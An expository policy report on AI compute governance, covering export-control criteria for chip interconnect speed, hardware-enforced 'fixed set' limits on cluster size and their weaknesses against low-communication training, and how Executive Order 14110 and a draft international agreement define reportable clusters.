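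DeepSeek eliminated most of the remaining delay by scheduling each chip to compute on one group of tokens while another group was in transit. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic, and sent part of the data as 8-bit numbers to halve its size.

Each of DeepSeek's chips performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, slightly more than the roughly 310 trillion in the Apertus run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek's report also has no matching run on H100s, so it's unclear how much the slower links hindered training, though they evidently didn't prevent DeepSeek from producing a very good model.

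An H800 is still far better connected than a gaming card. Besides its 400 GB/s links, each chip in DeepSeek's cluster had its own 400 Gbit/s network connection, which carries 50 GB/s each way. In a hall of gaming cards with Fire-Flyer 2's layout, each card's share of the network bandwidth would be about 3 GB/s, a sixteenth as much. But a gaming card does only about a sixth as much 16-bit arithmetic, so it produces less traffic per second. On these figures, V3's data exchanges would take two to three times as long as the computing, and training would run at a bit over a third of the cards' normal speed. This estimate ignores the cards' small memories, which would cause extra traffic. A developer determined to avoid AI chips might still accept that slowdown.

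### Why the Bureau dropped the link test

The October 2023 rule took effect on 17 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that some chips outside the original rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it covered. The A800 and H800 fit that description. Under the new criteria, any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, whatever the speed of its links.

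The Bureau also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. The test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the main limit by using more, smaller datacenter chips. A lower tier covered some less powerful chips, which exporters could sell to China after notifying the Bureau.

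One passage in the document contradicts this. A commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, and the Bureau replied that it was keeping that parameter. The new criteria don't include it, so the reply was probably a drafting mistake.

The table applies both rules to six Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published speeds. Link speeds count both directions.

| Chip | Score | Links | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
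|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The RTX 4090 is a surprising entry because it is a gaming card. Its score is a third of the H100's because the formula counts its fastest mode, which developers wouldn't normally use for training. Once link speed was no longer a criterion, the card was over the limit. The Bureau made an exception for chips not designed or marketed for datacenters. Exporters could send these to China without a licence after giving 25 days' notice, unless the Bureau objected. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

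The change extended export controls to one kind of low-interconnect hardware that the link test had excluded. Inspectors still lack a directory, because the notices cover only cards exported to certain countries. Non-datacenter chips that score below 4,800 are exempt, and a developer can buy more of those instead.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, is almost the reverse of the H800. Nvidia cut the computing power by 85% and kept the H100's full link speed. In both cases Nvidia reduced something the rule then in force measured and preserved the rest. This was especially easy under the 2022 rule, because a chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay below. The Bureau could have kept fast links as a separate ground for control, which would also have covered the H20.

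### A request for comment on 1 GB/s

At the end of the 2023 document, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models. In its one example, a manufacturer would sell a set of up to 256 AI chips, with their CPUs and network cards, and limit traffic between the set and anything outside it to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Such sets might then be exempt from the export controls on advanced chips.

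*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this proposal as a limit of 1 GB/s on communication between chips outside an approved pod, but the Bureau's wording applies the limit to the set as a whole. If each of the 256 chips could send 1 GB/s, the set could send 256 GB/s, and the 140 GB of updates from a 70-billion-parameter model would leave in about half a second. With 1 GB/s for the whole set, sending them would take 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

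The Bureau sketched how the chips might enforce the limit. Each device in the set would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, and would store its secret signing key in a tamperproof part of its silicon. The Bureau asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of how long they would take, what they would cost and how many customers would want such chips.

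### How a fixed set would work

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed the idea in 2024 and called it "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes it, drawing on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only with the others in it. Inside the pod, the chips exchange data at full speed. A "root of trust", a protected hardware component that the rest of the chip relies on for security checks, protects the list of permitted connections. The chips also test themselves for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any. Data can still leave the pod, but only through a connection too slow to join many pods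 into one large training cluster.

An attacker might need to compromise only a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could split a run between pods by data parallelism. Each pod would average its own updates internally, and the compromised devices would carry the averages between pods. The attacker could also send data out through a server's ordinary processor, avoiding the direct links between chips. Fire-Flyer 2 already averages its updates on ordinary processors for lawful reasons, so this route works. The Bureau's example partly addresses it by including the processors and network cards in the set.

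### The adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which the manufacturer doesn't decide in advance which chips belong together. Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip also has a cap on how many others it may communicate with, which only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can raise. The chips check the cap periodically and reduce or stop communication if the authority has lowered it.

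A cap that can be changed remotely would suit a licensing system, because a company with permission for a large training run could get a higher cap for a few months without buying new hardware. But the authority would need a secure way to send instructions to chips all over the world, and anyone who learned to forge those instructions could raise the cap too.

A cap on each chip's partners also doesn't limit the size of the cluster. Chips in a ring or a torus need only two or four partners each, however many chips there are. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip or a switch can normally detect only the devices directly connected to it. A chip with four permitted partners therefore can't determine whether it is part of a group of 16 or 16,000.

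To fix this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips encrypt everything they send one another. A regulator could then control cluster size by deciding how many chips receive the keys for the same group. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic through its PCIe slot, but O'Gara and colleagues expect its faster links would need similar circuits. Nvidia has since advertised encryption of those links in its next generation of chips, so part of the hardware exists for commercial reasons. Having the chips challenge one another to prove their identities at random moments would be cheaper but probably less secure.

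### What a single pod can still do

Neither design slows traffic inside a pod, so somebody who needs only one pod would hardly notice the limit. A pod of 256 H100s has about 20 TB of memory, enough to hold many copies of DeepSeek-V3. Users' questions and the model's answers are only text, which a 1 GB/s connection carries easily. A limit on links therefore does nothing to stop people from misusing an already trained model.

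Training within a pod would also continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to leave room for training at "a small or medium scale", and 256 chips can do quite a lot of training. At the original run's speed per chip, a single pod of 256 H800s would have finished V3's pretraining in about 14 months. With chips 2.5 times as fast, roughly the improvement from the H100 to the next generation, the same work would take just under six months. A pod limited by its number of chips gets more powerful with every new generation, so regulators would have to keep lowering that number to hold computing power at the same level.

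Reinforcement learning could even run across many pods, because downloading the 64 GB of new weights for a 32-billion-parameter model would take only about a minute at 1 GB/s.

### What it would cost lawful users

The limit could greatly slow a legitimate project such as Apertus. If its 4,096 chips were split into 16 fixed sets, each set would have to send and receive updates for all 70 billion parameters in every training step. Averaging those updates in a ring would take more than four minutes at 1 GB/s, while a training step actually took just under six seconds. The team would have had to switch to low-communication training or get an exemption. Scientists who run one large simulation over thousands of chips would have a similar problem, and might have no low-communication method to use.

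Fixed pods also make broken chips harder to replace. If each chip failed about once a year, as Google assumed in its simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo, a pod of 256 would have a failure roughly every day and a half. Many failures need only a restart, but sometimes an engineer has to replace the chip, and the others in a fixed pod would block the replacement as they would any outside chip. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question. An adjustable cap handles it more easily, because the new chip can prove its identity like any other.

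Buyers would benefit from encrypted links, which would make it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights by tapping the cables. Under the Bureau's example, the sets might also not need an export licence, so customers in restricted countries could buy chips they otherwise couldn't get. An American company that already has unrestricted access to ordinary chips would have much less reason to choose the sets.

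### Chips without the feature

A limit of this kind depends on keys and circuits inside the chip, so it can't cover chips that makers have already sold. Those chips can stay useful for a long time. DeepSeek released V3, which it trained on H800s, more than a year after the October 2023 rule ended the chip's unlicensed sale to China. A new security feature would take even longer to have an effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the engineer James Petrie, who says that hardware "typically takes years to design and manufacture" and that new chips then need more time to displace old ones.

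An American requirement also wouldn't apply to chips from makers outside the scheme, such as Huawei. Huawei already sells its own chips, including the 910C, in large numbers.

Gaming cards are the hardest case. O'Gara and colleagues say that some customers have bought large numbers of them and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. The cards may be cheaper than datacenter chips or help the buyer avoid export controls. Nvidia charges more for datacenter chips, so it might want to enforce its terms by building a limit on clusters into gaming cards too. But most owners use a single card for games, and it would be hard to justify making every card tamperproof to stop a few buyers from connecting thousands.

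### Low-communication training and the missing number

The most serious objection is that slow links hinder training less as training methods improve. DiLoCo and its successors were designed for links much slower than 1 GB/s. At 1 GB/s, the compressed exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 0.93 GB, would leave a fixed set in under a second.

The result is similar for Llama 3.1, a larger model that Scher and Thiergart use as an example. Ordinary training needs 131 GB/s from each pod, so a limit of 1 GB/s would slow it more than a hundredfold. But if Covenant-72B's methods achieved the same 2,200-fold saving on Llama 3.1, the requirement would fall to 0.06 GB/s and the limit would have no effect.

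The limit might still hinder a frontier run. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take around 570 sets of 256 H100s, and nobody has tested low-communication training with that many copies of a model. In a Covenant-style exchange, each set would also have to download a message from each of the other 569. For a 72-billion-parameter model, at 2 GB per message, these downloads would total over 1.1 TB and take about 19 minutes at 1 GB/s. But the Bureau's example requires the limit in only one direction, so a manufacturer could slow only the outgoing traffic and let downloads run at full speed.

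The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be easier to reach. Twenty groups of 256 H100s could do it in about two months, and Google has already trained models across eight separate groups with little loss of quality.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no published calculation of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s is a partial answer, but it is 8,000 times stricter than the Bureau's example. Nobody seems to have calculated how much other computing would still be possible at speeds between these two. O'Gara and colleagues leave open both the pod's size and the speed of its outside connection.

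Any speed limit would also need regular revision. Ansari's survey cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the long-term usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable" because of progress in distributed training. A regulator can tighten a limit in software if the chips allow remote changes, but cannot change a speed that the maker has fixed in silicon.

### In the chip or at the switch

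Ansari rates networking limits built into chips as speculative because no chips with such limits exist, and gives external limits on cluster size the higher rating of near-term. The ratings differ mostly because external limits don't require new chips. Inspectors could put a slow connection between two groups of existing chips today, as in Scher and Thiergart's scheme.

A limit at the switch works only where inspectors can install and check the equipment, so it doesn't help with hidden buildings. The operator could also bypass it by running cables directly between machines. A limit in the chip applies wherever the chip goes, including buildings that inspectors don't know about. This is a big advantage against undeclared clusters and probably justifies research into chip-level limits despite the long wait.

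The two options also affect different people. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end datacenter AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2023 (0.00025%). A requirement for those chips would affect almost no one else. Switches carry all kinds of traffic, and O'Gara and colleagues ask how a switch could enforce a limit without harming other work.

Cluster management software is a third possible place for the limit. It already tracks which chips are connected, so it would be the easiest choice for a cooperative operator. However, a cheating operator could probably alter it, and datacenters use many network designs and management programs, so one standard version might not work everywhere.

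American export rules do cover switches in one situation, when the buyer intends to use them in a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts supplies for these supercomputers, which it defines as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. By Nvidia's figures, about 2,400 RTX 4090s would reach the 32-bit threshold, and they would easily fit in that space. An exporter who knew a switch was going into such a cluster would therefore seem to need a licence, even for an ordinary Ethernet model.

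The same definition leaves out chips scattered over many sites. The Bureau said it meant thousands of processor cores in one location with a fast interconnect, and excluded computers joined over long distances through the internet. Even for a single building, the control depends on what the exporter knows. One commenter warned that an operator could start below the limit and quietly add equipment later. The Bureau answered that exporters should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it didn't expect them to get a signed statement from every computer user in China.

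### Link speed in American rules since 2025

Link speed briefly became a criterion for US export controls again in April 2025. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the government told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Fast links alone could trigger the requirement, so a chipmaker couldn't avoid it by cutting computing power.

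That letter may explain why, that August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, listed interconnect speed among four measures the Bureau was already using for AI chips. The committee wanted the Bureau to use all four to set a moving limit, based on yearly intelligence assessments of China's own chips.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Neither limit covers the links between chips, since DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory. Nvidia's H200, one of the Bureau's examples, has links of 900 GB/s, so approved Chinese buyers can get chips with links 50% faster than the level that triggered the 2022 controls. Tang and Tran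 (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that in the short term H200 sales will help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power for frontier training. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also sets its limit in TPP.

The fixed set remains a proposal. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests stricter controls for chips that lack security features, and gives fixed sets with slow outside connections as one way for a chip to qualify for looser controls. It also cautions that some of the mechanisms it lists may need years of research and development.

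## Defining a reportable cluster by network speed

A speed limit built into chips would take years to reach most clusters. A government could order owners to report existing clusters much sooner, but the order would have to define a cluster. A building with 100,000 chips might contain a single machine or the separate computers of a thousand customers, and only the single machine is much use for a large training run.

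Two texts define a reportable cluster very differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, applied only to clusters on the scale of the largest AI datacenters. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed the other text, a draft international agreement to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Rahman calls the agreement the most restrictive compute governance proposal in the literature.

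### Executive Order 14110

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department was to define "large", but the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set conditions for the meantime. A cluster had to meet all three:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
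- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- Together they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Two machines count as "transitively" connected if data can travel from one to the other through switches or other machines. This matters because most machines in a large network have no cable running directly between them.

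The order used the same definition for a second purpose. It told Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. Until Commerce chose other criteria, a run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions. If a foreign customer had divided such a run between two datacenters, the co-location wording would have exempted it, however fast the link between them. (American developers had to report any model above 10²⁶, wherever they trained it.)

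### The Commerce Department's changes

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the order's figure of 10²⁰ but raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024).

The Bureau gave no reason for the new speed. It would have made little difference to new AI clusters, since 400 Gbit/s is normal in a modern datacenter, but older designs could have fallen outside the definition. For example, each server in DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 has a 200 Gbit/s connection, which meets the order's speed threshold but not the proposal's. Fire-Flyer 2 would not have been reportable under either, because its 10,000 chips reach only about 3% of the computing limit.

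The Bureau also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter, which probably mattered more. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s at each of two sites and joins the sites with very fast fibre. Each site would be a separate cluster below the limit under the order, but together they would be one cluster above it under the proposal. However, the Bureau kept the words "data center networking", so sites that exchange updates over ordinary internet connections would still have counted separately.

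In a third change, the Bureau specified that owners should leave out sparsity when they add up their computing capacity. Sparsity lets Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles the top speed that Nvidia advertises. The Bureau hadn't made the rule final when Trump revoked the order.

### The draft agreement

The draft agreement applies to a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster of them, once its "aggregate effective computing capacity" exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of three things is true:

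- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate hosts or chassis (the boxes that hold the chips) adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough under the draft, whereas the order required all of its conditions to be met. A slow network was enough to exempt a building from the order, but not from the draft, which counts chips in the same building together. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips, just too few to be covered.

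The drafters chose 16 partly because of the price. A set of 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that much hardware. The number also fits the agreement's limits on training, which would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². If 16 H100s work with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, they perform:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

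At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore complete a small training run, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

Smaller clusters are also harder to find. The drafters think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They accept that a threshold of 16 chips will be hard to enforce, but might still lower it to eight.

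The 25 Gbit/s threshold is meant to be faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so that people don't become part of a cluster just by being online. It is also meant to be low enough to make it difficult to train across several sets of chips that are each below the limit.

The wording of this condition needs work. If "adds up" means the total over a whole network, 30 office computers with 1 Gbit/s connections would exceed 25 Gbit/s. The drafters' notes suggest they meant the link between one chassis and another, which is a much more sensible test.

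### A hundred thousand chips or sixteen

The order's limit is in operations per second and the draft's is in H100-equivalents, so a comparison needs a conversion. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

10²⁰ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6,300

The order's limit was about 101,000 H100s, which would cost about $3.2 billion at the drafters' price per chip. The draft's limit is about 6,300 times lower.

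The first figure assumes 16-bit operations, but the order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips would reach the limit if 8-bit operations counted, and about 25,000 if sparsity counted too. The proposed rule would have excluded sparsity but didn't specify 8-bit or 16-bit operations. The draft agreement avoids this problem by defining an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

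The order mostly covered buildings that outsiders could have found without a report. A cluster at its limit, 101,000 H100s, would need about 120 MW, based on the 6 MW that Scher and Thiergart give for 5,000 H100s. That is above the minimum that the Federation of American Scientists gives for its satellite methods. By the same ratio, 16 H100s need only about 19 kW, so the draft also covers clusters that outsiders would almost certainly overlook.

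### Three lawful installations

Three examples show the differences. Stargate Abilene will have around 1,019,000 H100-equivalents when all eight buildings are running. The other two examples are invented. One is a university cluster of 128 H100s in 16 servers, joined at 400 Gbit/s. The other is a company's hall of 30,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, rented out for rendering films and joined by an office-grade 10 Gbit/s network.

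| Installation | Executive Order 14110 | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Covered: meets all three conditions | Covered: over 16 H100-equivalents in one place |
| University cluster | Exempt: too little computing power | Covered: over 16 H100-equivalents in one place |
| Hall of gaming cards | Exempt: too little computing power and too slow a network | Covered if gaming cards count as AI chips: over 16 H100-equivalents in one place |

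The Commerce Department's proposal would give the same results as the order.

Abilene has about ten times the order's computing limit. Its eight buildings may not count as a "single datacenter", but each has around 127,000 H100-equivalents and would qualify alone. If each building had half as many, the company would have to report only if the whole campus counted as a single datacenter.

The university cluster has a fast network in one building, so it meets two of the order's conditions, but it falls short on computing power by a factor of nearly 800. Under the draft, it is eight times over the limit.

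The hall of gaming cards does about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 5,000 H100s, or 5% of the order's limit. Even if the company had a million cards, which would exceed that limit, the 10 Gbit/s network would still exempt it. That is a serious gap in a rule meant to find places where someone could train a large model, since Google's four-region training run used links slower than 10 Gbit/s.

Under the draft agreement, the hall has more than 300 times the permitted computing power, and its slow network doesn't exempt it. But it is unclear whether the hall contains AI chips. The draft defines these as chips designed mainly for AI but adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The drafters' notes say that any chips that could train or run AI should count once their combined computing power passes the limit. On that reading, the draft closes the gap that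 Shavit left for consumer hardware, at least for cards gathered in one building.

If the company spread its cards over thousands of homes and offices, the order's co-location condition would exempt them all. The draft's third condition could still apply, because it has no minimum speed or location requirement. INTELLECT-1, for example, used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. Every site was below the limit, but together they had 112 chips and were "networked to perform workloads together". This condition is hard to check because it depends on what the chips are doing. An inspector can count chips and read the speed on a network card, but usually can't tell from the equipment whether a machine is exchanging updates with others across the country.

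### What a speed condition is for

The order's speed condition distinguished machines that could work together from machines that were only in the same building. A large commercial datacenter may house computers that hundreds of customers use for unrelated work. If total computing power had been the only test, its owner might have had to report all these machines as one AI cluster.

The draft agreement has no such protection within a building. If three university research groups each buy a server with eight H100s and keep them in the same basement, their 24 chips count as a covered cluster, even if the servers share no network and the groups have no contact with each other. A final text might exempt such cases, but that would require a way to distinguish them from a single developer who had registered the servers under three names.

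When the order appeared in 2023, a network speed of 100 Gbit/s was a reasonable sign that machines could train a large model together. Low-communication training has since made that sign less reliable, and the Bureau's change to 300 Gbit/s went in the wrong direction. A regulator could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more ordinary equipment, such as servers with 25 Gbit/s ports. At the speeds that participants in Covenant-72B used, the threshold would cover so many office and home networks that it would no longer distinguish training clusters from ordinary computers.

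A regulator could also replace the speed condition with a test of who controls the machines. All the chips that one company owns or rents would count together, regardless of their location or network connection. The November 2026 rule on rented chips partly does this by adding up the computing power that linked datacenters supply to customers from the listed countries. A control test would exclude the research groups in the basement and still cover one developer with chips at 20 sites. It would need good ownership records, and it wouldn't cover volunteers who each own a few machines.

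### Splitting a run, and the limit on memory

Rahman's May 2026 modelling study finds that developers could split large training runs among clusters below the proposed reporting limits, though this would cost more than using one datacenter. The study recommends four remedies to regulators: a chip registry that verifies where chips are, whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections, and a limit on memory alongside the one on computing power. It rates the burden on everyone else as very low for whistleblower programmes and low for the other three.

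The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers who report violations of the chip export rules. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

The case for a memory limit is that computing speed determines how long a training run takes, while memory determines how large a model the chips can hold. The order and the 2025 draft agreement set thresholds only for speed. Rahman recommends that the draft also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

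Rahman's limit would affect few people who aren't already over the computing limit. Research workstations with four to eight chips and a standard eight-chip server with 640 GB of memory would be below Rahman's limit. Rendering farms would be exempt because their cards use GDDR, a different kind of memory.

That last exemption helps film studios, but it also exempts the hardware that worries people who rely on tracking AI chips. The 30,000 gaming cards in the example together have 720,000 GB of memory, more than 500 times Rahman's figure, and none of it would count. The draft's computing limit would still cover the hall. A regulator concerned about gaming cards could count all memory attached to graphics chips, but many more lawful businesses would then have to register.

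### Who would have to report

The order's high limit kept the reporting burden small. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the proposed rule to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

A company would have had to tell the Bureau every quarter about any such cluster it planned to acquire in the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. That would have given officials some warning before training began. The Bureau promised to keep the answers confidential. According to Mayer Brown, failing to report could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would have been trivial for the owner of a $3 billion cluster, so the prison term was probably the stronger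 deterrent.

The Bureau had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes the order as evidence that governments can run this kind of reporting scheme, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports were complete and accurate. The American, European and British systems all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

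The draft agreement would require far more of owners. Within 120 days, each country would move its covered clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type, number and links of every chip, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and at least 14 days' notice, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

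For the university, this could mean sending its 16 servers to a larger datacenter and using them remotely. The drafters don't think this would be much of a burden, since cloud customers already work this way. It would probably suit researchers who only need computing time, but not engineers who experiment on the hardware.

Training on a covered cluster could also expose private data. The university would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before starting it and hand over the training code. Its 128 chips would reach that threshold in less than a day. The agreement's staff could examine the training data, with logging and other safeguards for medical records, trade secrets and bank data. A hospital training a model on patients' scans might reasonably object even if it trusted the safeguards.

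The draft could affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI. It defines an H100-equivalent as either 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a total processing performance of 15,840. The two figures agree for an H100 but not for an RTX 4090, which counts as about a sixth of an H100 on the first measure and a third on the second. A gaming café would pass the limit with 97 of these cards on the first measure or 48 on the second. The drafters are right that nobody would pass it with a few old consoles, but a busy café is a more realistic case and would need an explicit exemption.

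Honest owners would bear most of these burdens. A university would register its cluster, but someone hiding a cluster of 50 chips wouldn't, and the drafters expect clusters that small to be difficult to find. A registration requirement would still make an undeclared cluster a violation in itself. A less intrusive version could ask owners of small clusters only for an address and a chip count, and keep inspections and access to training data for much larger clusters.

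A low limit also becomes harder to maintain over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To catch the same models, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three, when it would cover people with two to four good gaming cards at home. The drafters doubt that monitoring consumer computers would work and consider it wrong in any case. They also want to restrict research into better training methods, partly so that the limit never has to go that low.
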